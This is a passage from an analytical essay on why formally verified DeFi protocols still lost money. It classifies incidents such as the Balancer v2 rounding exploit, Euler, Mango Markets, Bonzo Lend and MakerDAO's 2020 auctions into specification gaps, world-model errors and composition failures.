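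Even inside it, ARIA doesn't rely on the proofs alone. ARIA warns in the call that a specification may be incomplete, that the threat model may omit real attacks and that assumptions in the trusted base may fail in use. These are three of the four ways the lending pool could lose money despite a valid proof. ARIA therefore planned to pay an independent team to attack each verified system. In every eight-week cycle, the builders have six weeks to write and prove their software, and the attackers, who can see all of the work, then have one week to break it. The last week is for studying the results and choosing the next target. By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and on the code that runs on millions of Android devices.

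## Specification gaps: when the proved property was too weak

ARIA's attackers can look for a specification gap, a weakness in which the proof is valid and the environment assumptions W are true, but the requirement R still fails.

The same missing check can be a specification gap in one project and an ordinary bug in another. The lending pool had a specification gap when its only rule limited new loans, because borrowers could take back their collateral after borrowing. If the specification also forbids withdrawals that leave a debt above the 80% limit, the prover finds the missing check before anyone uses the pool. If developers write that rule but never run the prover, or change the code afterwards without rerunning it, the missing check is a coding error that a proof would have caught. The pool's $300 loss on overpriced tokens was a world-model error, because checking the 80% limit could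 not have caught the false price.

### Balancer v2

The largest known specification gap in DeFi is probably the one at Balancer, an automated exchange. On 3 November 2025 attackers drained more than $100 million from its second version on nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) estimated the loss at about $128 million. The Block's *Balancer plans to distribute $8 million in recovered funds* put the amount rescuers recovered at roughly $28 million. Most of the affected pools were Composable Stable Pools, which trade assets that have nearly equal values or a known exchange rate.

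Certora had formally verified these pools. It ran its prover on their contracts between June and September 2022, and two of its researchers also reviewed the code by hand. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) describes the code as correct "with respect to the formal rules", which Certora and Balancer had written together. Three days after the loss, Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) listed the two properties it had proved:

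- The pool tokens that users hold never add up to more than the total supply.
- Nobody can create new pool tokens without a corresponding increase in the pool's total assets.

Both properties remained true while the attackers emptied the pools through swaps, exchanging one asset for another and paying slightly too little each time. Neither property limits what a pool may give away in a swap, because the first covers only the number of pool tokens and the second only their creation. Suppose a pool with $1,000 of assets undercharges every trader by 90 cents.

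| | At the start | After 1,000 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Total supply of pool tokens | 100 | 100 |
| Pool tokens that users hold | 100 | 100 |
| Assets in the pool | $1,000 | $100 |
| Assets per pool token | $10 | $1 |

When nobody is creating pool tokens, the proved properties cover only the first two rows, and those rows don't change. A pool that gave its assets away for nothing would also satisfy both properties. Certora writes that the properties ensured that "user balances always reflected actual underlying assets held by the pool", but as worded they ensure much less.

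### "Expected to be minimal"

The undercharging came from rounding. Smart contracts calculate in whole numbers of a very small unit (an ether has 10¹⁸ of them), so they often have to round, and by convention they should round in the pool's favour. When a trader asked for a certain amount of an asset, Balancer's code multiplied that amount by a scaling factor, rounded the result down when it should have rounded up, and calculated the payment from the rounded figure. The pool therefore charged for slightly less than it handed over.

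Balancer's programmers knew about this. They noted in a code comment that the function rounds all amounts in the same direction, "as the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal", and that there is no error unless another contract replaces the scaling function. This was reasonable in early 2021, when the scaling factor only adjusted for tokens with different numbers of decimal places. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, report that from July 2021 Balancer added new types of pool that replaced the scaling function and included an exchange rate in the factor, so the results were no longer whole numbers. OpenZeppelin audited Balancer twice that year, but neither audit covered the new pools. Brener and colleagues also say that the comment lost its warning about replacing the function, although the code that Certora reproduces still has it.

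Rounding down loses less than one unit, which is a large share of a small amount and a negligible share of a large one. At an exchange rate of 1.09, 10 units should count as 10.9, but the code counts them as 10, an error of about 8%. For a billion units, the error is less than one part in a billion. Balancer's pools normally held far more than that, but traders could push a pool's balances very low, as the attackers did.

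The loss counts as a specification gap because the size of the error followed from the code and the amounts it accepted, so a prover could in principle have checked it. The comment did record a false assumption, but a world-model error requires a false assumption about something outside the verified code. The loss was not a composition failure either, because the new scaling function was part of a contract that Certora verified.

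### How a simpler model hid the error

The rule was missing partly for technical reasons. These pools compute their prices with a library of functions called StableMath, and Certora replaced those functions with simpler ones for its proofs. Certora now says this made the proofs easier but can "mask small, compounding rounding discrepancies".

Sagiv, Hoenicke and colleagues from Certora and Tel Aviv University had described Certora's technique for square roots a year earlier, in *Harnessing SMT Solvers for Formally Verifying DeFi Protocols*. The technique gives the prover only a few facts about a difficult function. In code from Uniswap, another exchange, they used it to cut the number of operations that solvers handle badly from about 90 to 3. The solver had run out of time on one rule for the original code, but it proved the rule in 36 minutes after the change.

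As with the square root, the proof still covers the real function if the stated facts are true of it, so a sound simplification could not have made Certora's two properties look true when they were false. But it does limit the choice of further properties. If the prover is given only the fact that taking out more costs more, it can't determine whether the pool charges enough, because a function that always charges half the right price also satisfies that condition. A rule that every swap must be fully paid for would then fail on good code as well as bad, and an engineer would have to restore the arithmetic to tell them apart.

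A simplification that treats division as exact is more dangerous. Real code rounds when it divides, so the simplified function is wrong about the code, and the model leaves out rounding altogether. Certora openly used this simplification for one of its Aave rules in 2020. In its analysis of the Balancer loss, Certora does not specify which kind of simplification it used for StableMath in 2022.

### Trail of Bits' account

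Trail of Bits, a security firm that also reviewed Balancer v2, puts more weight on how hard it was to judge the danger than on proofs. In April 2021 it found several similar rounding problems with a fuzzer, a program that feeds code many random inputs and checks for broken rules, and it added an appendix on rounding to its report. In October 2021 it reported a problem in the way another type of Balancer pool used StableMath, which it now says was the same vulnerability. Its reviewers couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit the problem in those pools, so they rated it "undetermined severity" and recommended thorough fuzz testing.

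In September 2022 Trail of Bits reviewed the Composable Stable Pools themselves, but the agreed scope explicitly excluded StableMath, the pools' arithmetic. Certora finished its work on the same pools that month, according to Balancer's list of reviews, which carries the warning "Audits are not a guarantee of correctness". Certora's work used a simplified version of the arithmetic.

Trail of Bits adds that in 2021 the industry did not consider rounding a serious risk, because the big thefts at the time relied on stolen keys and faulty access controls. Rounding attacks became common only from 2023. I see no reason to doubt this, and it applies to specifications in general, because people write rules against the dangers they have in mind.

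Sagiv and colleagues put total losses from rounding errors at $232 million by October 2024, a year before the attack on Balancer.

### The two properties Certora named afterwards

With hindsight, Certora identified two properties that would have caught this kind of error:

- Swapping one token for another and then back never yields more than the original amount.
- No operation by a user lowers the value of a single pool token.

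In the imaginary pool above, the first swap lowers the value of a pool token from $10 to $9.991, which violates the share-value rule. This rule is also stronger than the round-trip rule. If no single operation lowers the value, no sequence of operations can, whereas the round-trip rule covers only two swaps at a time. Suppose a pool exchanges A for B and B for C at one to one in both directions, gives 1.1 A for each C, and gives 0.9 C for each A. No round trip between two tokens makes a profit, and swapping 1 A for C and back returns only 0.99 A. But a trader who swaps 1 A for B, then B for C, then C for A ends up with 1.1 A.

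The share-value rule has its own difficulty because someone must define the value of a mixture of tokens. If the specification reuses the code's formula, it may also reproduce its rounding error. Trail of Bits considers the industry's usual rule, that rounding must favour the protocol, insufficient for errors that build up over several operations. It wants developers to write down every assumption about precision and rounding, with at least an informal proof of each.

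Stronger properties are also harder to prove. Balancer designed its third version to be simpler, and it does not have the rounding error, but its central contract was still too complex for Certora's prover. Certora therefore proved the round-trip rule on simplified pools and added tests for what the prover could not handle. On Andronick's two scales, the property became stronger, but the model became less faithful to the real code.

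### MakerDAO's accounting equation

MakerDAO issues DAI, a token meant to be worth one dollar, by lending it to people who post collateral. Its contracts are supposed to obey what the developers call the Fundamental Equation of DAI:

all DAI in existence = all borrowers' debt + unbacked debt

Before launch, the contracts had been formally verified in the sense described in DappHub's *k-dss*, against a specification of when each function succeeds, when it fails and what it changes. Barry and Kirstein report in *When Invariants Aren't* that people had known the equation since at least 2018 and believed it was provable. When engineers from MakerDAO and Certora finally gave it to Certora's prover, they got a counterexample. DAI had been in use since November 2019, and by May 2022 there was about $6.5 billion of it.

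The flaw was in how the contracts record interest. For each type of collateral, they store a base amount of debt and a rate that grows over time, and the real debt is the product of the two. At 5% a year, the rate reaches 1.1025 after two years, so a new loan of 110.25 DAI is recorded as 100. The function that introduces a new type of collateral checks that its rate is 0, then sets it to 1. But another function could return the rate of an existing type to 0. If somebody then introduced that type again, its old base amount would count as debt again, although nobody had received any new DAI. Only MakerDAO's governance and contracts it trusted could call these functions, and governance could do far worse damage in other ways, so no funds were at risk.

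Nobody lost anything, so this was a flaw in the reasoning rather than a specification gap in the full sense. It is still instructive because the earlier specification described every function, and correct descriptions of every function are enough to determine whether the equation holds. But someone still has to work that out, and until 2022 people had simply believed that the equation held. Certora's prover worked it out by induction, checking whether the equation holds at the start and whether each function preserves it.

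Even a proof of the equation would have guaranteed less than the equation's name suggests, because unbacked debt is one of the terms. The equation can therefore hold while the system is losing money, as MakerDAO did in its collateral auctions of March 2020.

Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) used this case to argue that developers should normally start with fuzzing because it gives similar results to formal verification with much less skill and time. The firm's engineers wrote the equation as a test, and their fuzzer broke it in less than a minute on an ordinary computer. They consider the tool "important but secondary" and put writing good invariants at 80% of the work. Trail of Bits sells that work, and its engineers already knew which equation to test, but the result suggests that developers could have found the flaw years earlier with a quick test. However,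 a fuzzer could not have shown that the corrected equation always holds, and, like a prover, it needs someone to write the rule.

### Euler, before and after

The lending protocol Euler lost about $197 million on 13 March 2023. The money was later recovered, and Zellic's *Euler* (2023) reviews the contract through which users could reclaim it. Veridise explains that every function that moved a user's assets checked that the user was still solvent, except one that let users donate to the protocol's reserves. Euler's developers had added that function as part of a fix for a different bug, according to The Block's *Euler returns to launch v2 modular DeFi lending protocol following 31 audits*. CryptoPotato reports that Omniscia, one of Euler's auditors, said the function was outside the scope of its audits and that another auditor had reviewed it.

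The function behind the first Euler loss was audited, but no formal proof seems to have covered it. Nobody could have had a valid proof that users stay solvent after every operation, because the code did not have that property. The loss came from a coding error that trying to prove that property would have caught, not from a specification gap.

Euler's developers made that property a central goal of the second version. Certora worked on the new lending contracts from March to May 2024 and proved what both firms call the "Holy Grail". Sagiv and colleagues quote Euler's chief executive as saying that the proof ensures "that accounts stay healthy under all conditions" and would have prevented the 2023 loss.

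This is the best evidence for the view that stronger specifications are the answer. The property covers every function, including any that developers add later, as long as they rerun the prover. It doesn't refer to donations or any other attack, so whoever wrote it didn't have to foresee one. Certora's *The Holy Grail* makes the attractive point that a specification can be easier to understand than the exploits it rules out.

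However, how much the property rules out depends on its exact wording. Euler Finance's *Securing Euler* says that a user's health should not change unless the user's balances or the prices of the assets do. Read literally, this would have allowed the 2023 loss, because a donation changes the donor's balance. The chief executive's version would have ruled the loss out, but "under all conditions" is too strong, since a fall in prices can make an account unhealthy without anybody calling a function. Euler Finance more carefully describes the proof as holding "across the relevant system model". Most depositors will read only these English descriptions and not the formal rule, which has a single meaning.

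The property also does not cover some other requirements. It protects lenders against borrowers whose collateral is too small, but every borrower's account could stay healthy while a rounding error let some depositors withdraw more than their share. Certora checks for such errors with separate rules. Euler Finance lists oracle, liquidity, governance, integration and operational risks among those that remain. The stronger specification solved the problem it described, but that problem had already cost Euler's developers $197 million, which is partly why they could describe it so well.

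### Can anyone know that a specification is complete?

To prove that a specification is complete, one would have to compare it with a precise statement of everything people require, and anyone who had such a statement could use it as the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues reserve Level 7, the top of their scale, for something like this, and no DeFi project is close to it. Certora and Trail of Bits disagree about tools but agree about where the difficulty lies. Certora (2026) writes that "choosing what to prove is most of the work", which is close to Trail of Bits' figure of 80%.

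A Certora white paper of June 2022 describes mutation testing, which can find some of these gaps. A tool makes small changes to the code and runs the prover on each altered version. If an altered version still passes, the specification may have a gap. If Balancer's scaling function had been changed to round up instead of down, both versions would presumably have satisfied the two proved properties, suggesting that the specification did not restrict the direction of rounding. A person would then have to decide whether this mattered, because many such changes are harmless. Balancer's programmers had already considered the direction of rounding and had written in their comment that it didn't matter much.

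Sagiv and colleagues, who list "Specs are hard" first among their challenges, also use unsatisfiable cores to identify the parts of a program that the solver needed for a proof. If no proof needed a piece of code, the specification does not constrain it. Certora has held public contests in which more than 100 people wrote over 5,000 rules for more than $500,000 in prizes. A crowd will think of more dangers than one team does, but the number of rules does not measure what they leave out.

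Properties that people name after a loss are weak evidence on their own, because one can always write a rule that forbids what has just happened. They count for more if somebody had stated them beforehand, and Certora's case is fairly good. Sagiv and colleagues listed the rule against profiting from swapping back and forth as a basic property of automated exchanges a year before the Balancer loss. The rule that a healthy account should stay healthy was on Certora's list for Aave in 2020, more than two years before Euler's loss, though marked as not yet formally specified.

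So these rules existed before the losses, and proofs could plausibly have prevented both. But apparently nobody checked Balancer's old pools against the round-trip rule, which looks worse given that Certora already knew the rule and the pools still held over $100 million. Certora's analysis also reports no run of the prover on the old code with the two new properties, so its statement that they would have caught the error is expert judgement, not a test result. The prover might have run out of time, since it had trouble with even the simpler third version.

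Better evidence would come from fixing a list of rules in advance and then counting how many later losses they would have excluded. The rules from Certora's contests would be a reasonable place to start.

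## World-model errors: prices, liquidity and behaviour that the proof took for granted

A longer list of rules could have prevented Balancer's loss, because the fault was in code that a prover could check. The lending pool that lent $800 against tokens worth $500 had no such fault. Losses like this come from world-model errors, which are false assumptions about markets, people or data.

In lending, these errors come in three kinds. A price error occurs when the oracle reports a price that differs from the market price. A liquidity error occurs when the reported price matches the market price, but nobody could sell all of the collateral at that price. A behaviour error occurs when people the design depends on, such as liquidators, don't act as the designers expected.

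The pool's $300 loss came from a price error, but a liquidity error can produce the same loss even when the oracle is accurate. Suppose the only place to sell the tokens is an automated exchange that holds 100 tokens and $1,000 and keeps the product of the two constant. The price is $10, as the oracle reports. When the pool sells the borrower's 100 tokens there, the exchange ends up with 200 tokens and $500. The pool receives the other $500 and is again $300 short.

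In general, someone who sells s tokens to an exchange that holds x of them receives on average x ÷ (x + s) of the quoted price, ignoring fees. A loan of 80% of the quoted value is covered only if this fraction is at least 0.8, so s can be at most a quarter of x. With a 50% lending limit, s could be as large as x. The amount s has to include the collateral from all borrowers that might need selling at the same time.

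Some lending protocols therefore set a supply cap, the maximum amount of a token that they accept as collateral. The cap turns part of an assumption about the market into a rule that a prover can check. Somebody still has to choose the cap, and it becomes too high if liquidity providers move their tokens elsewhere.

### Bonzo Lend

Late on Friday 10 July 2026, somebody deposited a few dollars' worth of tokens in Bonzo Lend, a lending protocol on the Hedera network, and borrowed about $9.05 million. Bonzo's preliminary incident report, as summarised in The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million*, attributes the loss to a flaw in a program from Supra, an oracle provider. Supra calls the program a verifier, but it checks price updates and has nothing to do with mathematical proof. The flaw let through a vastly inflated price for a token called SAUCE.

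The borrower took $6.63 million in USDC, a token worth a dollar, and about $2.4 million in Hedera's own currency, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bonzo Lend exploited for $9 million in oracle attack*. The owner of a second wallet borrowed about $1 million more, claimed to be acting in the protocol's interest and promised to return it. Bonzo said it would reimburse affected users with support from the Hedera Foundation, which would shift the loss from depositors to the project and its backers.

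A lending limit protects a pool against small price errors, but not against one this large. If the collateral was worth $5 and the limit was 80%, the reported price must have been more than two million times the true price.

The false assumption was that any price that passes Supra's check is close to the token's trading price. Bonzo's developers had not relied on it everywhere. QuillAudits, a security firm, points out that USDC and Hedera's currency had price feeds from both Supra and a second provider, Chainlink, while SAUCE did not. Someone had apparently considered the danger of a single feed, at least for the larger assets.

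A proof could have covered part of this assumption, because Supra's check was a program. A prover might have found the flaw if someone had written down which updates the program should accept. Since the flaw lay in another component's code, Bonzo's loss is also a composition failure. But even a flawless check establishes only that a price came from the right source, not that the price matched the market.

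QuillAudits recommends adding a second price feed for every asset the pool accepts as collateral and comparing the two before using a price. If the pool accepts a price only when the feeds agree within 5%, one can prove that the price is within about 5% of the true one as long as *at least one* feed is right. This is a weaker assumption than assuming that a particular feed is right, and it would probably have been true in July 2026. However, the pool would have to stop lending whenever either feed failed, and two feeds that take their data from the same exchanges can be wrong together.

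QuillAudits also reports Hedera's statement that Bonzo's own contracts worked as designed. No formal proof appears to have covered those contracts, but a proof like the one for the lending pool would have stayed valid throughout the attack.

### Fixed prices on Morpho

On Morpho, a lending protocol, the price errors came from oracles that worked as their creators intended. Anyone can open a separate market there by choosing an asset to lend, an asset to accept as collateral, a lending limit and an oracle. Nobody can change these choices afterwards. Morpho has formal proofs for its core contracts, and its *Formal Verifications* page gives their scope, dates and tools. These proofs can't show that a market's oracle is accurate, because the market's creator picks the oracle, which may even be a contract that always returns the same number.

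A token that is supposed to hold a steady value may trade in a very thin market, where one large sale can push the price down for an hour and trigger the liquidation of sound loans. Fixing the price prevents these liquidations, but it also hides a real collapse in the token's value.

In November 2025 Stream Finance announced that an outside fund manager had lost about $93 million of Stream's assets. Its token xUSD lost most of its value, but some Morpho markets kept using a fixed price for it. The same thing happened in March 2026 when Resolv's stablecoin, a token meant to be worth one dollar, failed.

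A hypothetical example shows how a fixed price can lose lenders' money. A borrower posts 1,000 tokens, which the market values at a fixed $1 each, and borrows 90% of that value, or $900. The token then falls to 30 cents, so the collateral is worth $300 and the loan is $600 short. The health factor is still 0.9 × 1,000 ÷ 900 = 1, so liquidators are not allowed to liquidate the loan. Even when interest on the debt brings the health factor below 1, they have no reason to do so, because they would lose money. With a 5% bonus, a liquidator who repays $100 receives 105 tokens, which sell for $31.50. Meanwhile, the market still lends 90 cents on a token worth 30 cents, so the loss can grow until the lenders' money runs out.

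Lenders to the affected market bear this loss, while Morpho's other markets are unaffected unless they accept the same token. The loss is shared unequally because, as long as the market counts the bad loans at full value, lenders who withdraw early are repaid in full from the remaining cash, leaving none for those who withdraw late. Many of the market's lenders will not have chosen it themselves, because they deposited in a vault, a fund whose manager (a "curator") spreads the money over several markets. Stream's $93 million was a loss in its own fund, so it doesn't measure what Morpho's lenders lost.

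The assumption here was that xUSD would always be worth the amount written in the oracle. Anyone could read that number in the oracle's code, so the assumption was as explicit as Dalrymple and colleagues could wish. It turned out to be false in public, yet four months later other markets were still relying on a fixed price for a different token.

A market creator who chose a fixed price knew that the oracle would not report a fall in the token's price, and was wrong only about the token. This was a world-model error, because no code could show whether Stream's fund manager would lose the money. A depositor who thought the oracle tracked the market price made a mistake that reading the oracle's code would have corrected, which looks more like a composition failure.

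A verifier could have taken the assumption as a premise and proved that every loan was covered. The proof would have been valid but useless, because whether the loans were covered depended almost entirely on whether the premise was true. A world model would have had to describe Stream's investments and the people managing them to derive the token's value instead of assuming it. A market price would have been a better premise because it can change when the facts do, though a lender who uses one must worry about thin trading.

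### Real prices in thin markets

To limit the danger of thin trading, Venus Protocol, a lending protocol on BNB Chain, accepted at most 14.5 million of a token called THE as collateral. Venus Protocol's *THE Market Incident Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that on 15 March 2026 an attacker got around this cap, posted 53.2 million THE and borrowed about $14.9 million. Liquidations recovered most of the borrowed money, but the protocol was left with just over $2 million of bad debt.

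Venus Protocol attributes the loss to low liquidity in THE and a weakness in the code that made the cap ineffective. Trying to prove that deposits stay below the cap would have exposed the weakness, just as trying to prove the missing rule would have at Euler. The assumption about the market was that it could absorb the sale of any amount of THE that the cap allowed. The attack didn't show whether this was true, because the attacker posted far more than the cap allowed. The loss therefore began with a coding error, and the thin market determined its size.

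In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of MNGO, the token of the trading and lending protocol Mango Markets, by trading with himself. He then used holdings whose value followed that price as collateral to borrow crypto worth about $110 million from the protocol's users, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. This was a liquidity error because real trades moved the price, whereas Bonzo received an invented one. A second oracle would have reported the same price as the first.

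Mango's code relied on the assumption that the price of the collateral does not depend on what the borrower does. By 2022, flash loans had made the danger of relying on this assumption familiar in DeFi. No formal proof appears to have covered Mango's code, and one probably would not have helped, because by most accounts the code did what its developers had designed it to do.

A designer could reduce what has to be assumed by limiting how much anyone can borrow against MNGO, and a prover can check that the code enforces the limit. If the limit is $1 million, the designer must still assume that moving the price would cost an attacker more than $1 million, which depends on how much other people are willing to trade. Without a limit, the designer must assume it would cost more than everything in the protocol is worth. Averaging the price over several hours also makes manipulation more expensive,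 because the attacker must keep the price up for longer, but then the oracle reports a real crash late.

Eisenberg later returned $67 million to Mango's DAO, through which MNGO holders vote on the protocol's affairs, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025). That left roughly $43 million. Mango Labs, a company behind the protocol, sued him for $47 million. Blockworks' *Mango Markets Wants Eisenberg To Pay Up* reports that his lawyers believed the DAO's vote had settled the matter and complained that the company had never explained the $47 million figure.

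### What "borrow" means

Eisenberg called his trades a "successful and legal trading strategy", but in April 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 the judge, Arun Subramanian, vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud for lack of evidence that he had deceived Mango.

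The wire fraud charge depended on whether pressing a button marked "borrow" amounts to a promise to repay. Subramanian found that Mango had no terms of service and that there was no trial evidence that borrowing there created any obligation. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" he wrote. Prosecutors had also argued that Eisenberg falsely implied that his collateral was valuable. Subramanian replied that the platform had measured the collateral's "actual value" automatically, so Eisenberg had not misrepresented anything.

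The platform had multiplied the quantity of collateral by its reported price. The whole loss depended on whether the result deserves to be called the actual value. People had traded at that price, although one of them was on both sides, but nobody could have sold the collateral for anything like $110 million. The difference between the reported value and what the collateral could be sold for may not matter when deciding whether Eisenberg had lied, which was the judge's task, but it matters a great deal to a depositor, who needs the loans to be sound.

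Prosecutors appealed, and in a brief of 22 December 2025 they argued that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep a "health ratio" above zero until they had repaid. They also wrote that Mango's algorithm was just computer code, no different in principle from the programs banks use to approve loans. In the terms used here, the prosecutors relied on the requirement as people understood it and the user guide described it, while the judge looked for a promise and found only what the code would let a user do.

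Even after the May 2025 ruling, an attacker who stays within a protocol's rules may still break the law by moving a price somewhere else. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that Subramanian considered the design of Mango's platform irrelevant to the alleged manipulation of MNGO on other exchanges, which he judged by its effect on the wider market. A designer can hope that the law deters attackers, but it would be unwise to build a proof on that, especially since the ruling.

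Related cases continued into 2026. Law360's *Eisenberg v. Mango Labs LLC et al* (2026) shows that Eisenberg and Mango Labs were opponents in a Wyoming contract case in January. The same month, a Manhattan judge refused to release Mango Labs from a settlement of nearly $700,000 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator.

### Auctions without bidders

MakerDAO's loss in March 2020 came from a wrong assumption about behaviour. Most of the collateral for its DAI loans was ether, Ethereum's own currency. On 12 March, as markets reacted to the pandemic, ether fell 43%, from $194 to $111, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*. About 1,200 borrowers no longer had enough collateral, and MakerDAO's contracts put their collateral up for auction. Liquidators, whom MakerDAO calls keepers, were supposed to compete for it by bidding DAI, but some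 auctions went to people who bid almost nothing.

MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) explains why nobody outbid the keepers who were bidding near zero. Only about four keepers were active across 4,447 auctions. One, run by the Maker Foundation, could not bid for several hours because network congestion caused technical problems. Another ran out of DAI, and the remaining two were submitting the near-zero bids. DAI had become so scarce that it traded as high as $1.126, and the exchanges where keepers might have bought more also had delays.

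The keepers' failures were not independent, because the same crash congested the network, used up their DAI and produced the wave of auctions they were needed for. If the failures had been independent, four keepers that were each out of action one day in twenty would all have been out on only one day in 160,000, or about once in 440 years, which a designer could have found reassuring.

Before MakerDAO launched these contracts, each function had been checked against its specification with formal proofs. If nobody tops a near-zero bid before the deadline, it wins without violating such a specification, because the bid is valid and the auction ends as it should.

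The trusted base did not fail either. Consensys, a company that develops Ethereum software, wrote that the network "capably handled" the surge. Average fees on 12 and 13 March were about seven times those of the following days, but Ethereum is meant to ration space through higher fees when too many people want it. A proof that assumes the blockchain works correctly does not assume that a particular bidder can get a transaction through in time at a reasonable price.

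The assumption was that whenever collateral came up for auction, bidders with enough DAI would compete for it before the auction closed. MakerDAO wrote three weeks after the event that the near-zero bids could not be challenged "as expected under normal market conditions", which more or less states the assumption. The code had always depended on that assumption, because it allowed near-zero bids to win.

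The biggest losers, according to the DeFi newsletter The Defiant, were the borrowers who got none of their ether back and the holders of MKR, the token that carries votes in MakerDAO. A borrower might owe 100 DAI against ether worth $140. In a competitive auction, the bidders pay off the debt and the borrower gets back most of the remaining $40, after a penalty. If someone wins the ether for nothing, the borrower keeps the 100 DAI but loses the $40, and MakerDAO is 100 DAI short.

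MKR holders lost money because the design made them cover losses that its other safeguards didn't prevent. MakerDAO put the shortfall at about 5.4 million DAI, more than Glassnode's estimate of $4.5 million. To cover it, the contracts created new MKR and auctioned it, which made existing MKR worth less. By 29 March they had sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million DAI, about 253 DAI each. This second kind of auction also needed bidders, and this time enough took part. The mechanism is a good example of how a design can prepare for a false assumption without its designers knowing which one will be false.

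A proof could have assumed that bidders compete and shown that auctions then cover the debt, but it would not have applied on 12 March. Another option is to allow for bidders who never come, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for people in general, and give each auction a minimum price. A prover could then show that no collateral is sold for less than, say, 80% of its reported value, whatever the bidders do. This would have stopped the giveaways, but it would not have guaranteed that the debts were covered, because the contracts might have been left holding unsold ether while its price fell. Ether worth $150 at the start of 12 March was worth about $86 at its lowest, too little to cover a debt of 100 DAI.

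A year after the crash, *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system* (Kjaeer, 2021) came close to providing the missing world model. The thesis derives requirements that MakerDAO's liquidations must meet for the protocol to be secure, and measures whether they did. The mechanism worked well most of the time but had trouble under stress. This makes it hard to estimate an assumption's reliability from how often it has held. Months of quiet auctions would have suggested a very low error rate, but the auctions mattered most when ether was collapsing, which was also when keepers were least able to bid.

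### "We never guaranteed the oracle"

The developers of a verified protocol can say they promised nothing about prices or bidders. Morpho has the strongest version of this defence. A proof about its core contracts that holds for any oracle also holds for one that returns a fixed number. The creators of the xUSD markets, not Morpho, chose how to price xUSD. Separate markets also confine the losses from a bad choice to the people who lent there. When a protocol chooses one oracle for everybody, a mistake can affect all its users, and Aave's wrong price cap shows that central choices can fail too.

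This is logically correct, because a wrong price does not refute a theorem of the form "if the price is right, the loan is covered". Engineers say similar things after many losses. Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, wrote that the contract in the $292 million rsETH bridge loss had done "exactly what it was designed to do".

The defence is less convincing as an answer to depositors, who wanted their money back. Once prices, liquidity and liquidators are excluded, the proof guarantees only that the code calculates correctly. That is worth having, since Balancer's depositors lost money to an arithmetic error, but it is a small part of what a lender needs. Depositors may also be unaware of the exclusion. An engineer who opens a market will understand that the proof does not cover the prices the oracle supplies, but someone who deposits in a vault may see only the words "formally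 verified" and an interest rate.

Someone also needs to be responsible for each assumption excluded from the proof. In Omohundro's version of the DNA synthesiser, a biosafety board is responsible for the list of permitted sequences. On Morpho, the creator of a market is in principle responsible for its oracle but may have no money of their own at risk, and a curator may earn fees on deposits while the depositors bear the losses. Neither can correct a fixed price once the market is open. A curator can only stop lending there and withdraw any money that hasn't been borrowed.

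## Composition failures: when each component was right about itself

A protocol's developers can leave an assumption unproved and rely on another program to make it true, as Morpho's developers did with oracles. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers do this deliberately. They prove each component separately, stating what they assume about the components it interacts with, and then check that those components' proofs establish the assumptions. In DeFi, different organisations often own the components, and there may be nobody responsible for that check.

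### Matching assumptions to guarantees

Suppose a lending pool gets its prices from a separate contract, the feed. The pool lends 80% of the reported value, and its developers prove

(price at most an hour old) and (token falls at most 10% in an hour) ⇒ collateral covers every new loan

Suppose a lending pool's developers prove that every loan is worth less than its collateral when it is made, assuming the collateral is worth at least 90% of the value reported by a price feed. The feed's developers prove that it always returns the last price its publisher sent. Both theorems are correct, but if the publisher sends nothing for a week while the token loses half its value, the pool still lends $800 against tokens worth $500.

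To combine the proofs, someone has to show that the feed's guarantee implies the pool's assumption about the price's age. The guarantee doesn't imply this, because the last price sent can be any age. The developers could make the feed refuse to return old prices, or make the pool check the date itself. Either way, lending stops if the publisher sends no new prices. They could also assume that the publisher sends a price every hour, which completes the proof but leaves depositors relying on the publisher to do so. Whichever option they choose, the 10% limit remains an assumption about the market.

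The reasoning is harder when two components depend on each other. If A is safe when B behaves, and B is safe when A behaves, it doesn't follow that either is safe. In the 1990s, Abadi and Lamport illustrated this problem with two components that each promise to output a 1 eventually if the other does. Both can output 0 forever without breaking their promises, because each promised a 1 only if the other output one.

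Circular guarantees do work if each component has to keep its guarantee for one step longer than its neighbour. Suppose two components both start at 0, and each guarantees to output 0 at the next step if the other has output only 0 so far. Neither can be the first to output anything else, because the other would have had to do so earlier. Misra and Chandy turned this idea into a proof rule for networks of communicating programs in 1981. Under their rule, a component's guarantee must hold at the start, and if its assumption has held up to some step, its guarantee must hold up to the next. Abadi and Lamport developed more general rules, which also require assumptions of the kind "nothing has gone wrong so far".

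These rules depend on a clear definition of a step. On a blockchain, one contract can call another before finishing its own work, and the second can call the first back, so a trade that a developer thinks of as one step may be several.

### Uniswap v1 and a token that called back

That mistake led to a loss at the first version of Uniswap, which launched in November 2018. It was a set of automated exchanges, each trading ether against one token using the usual constant-product formula. Anyone could open an exchange for any token, and nobody could change the exchange's code afterwards.

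In *Formal Specification of Constant Product (x × y = k) Market Maker Model and Implementation* (2018), Zhang, Chen and Park of Runtime Verification had formally analysed the pricing formula. They modelled both the ideal formula and the code's whole-number arithmetic, and showed that rounding does not make the product of the two balances fall. Their model treats a trade as a single step from one pair of balances to the next. The analysis did not cover the behaviour of every token that people might trade.

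On 18 April 2020 an attacker drained a few hundred thousand dollars from the exchange for imBTC, a token backed by bitcoin. The exchange's code relied on transfers doing nothing but moving tokens. But imBTC followed the ERC-777 standard, under which a transfer also notifies the contracts involved. This allows other code to run mid-trade, before the exchange's balances match. The token did what its standard prescribes, and the exchange's pricing formula gave the right answer for the balances it received.

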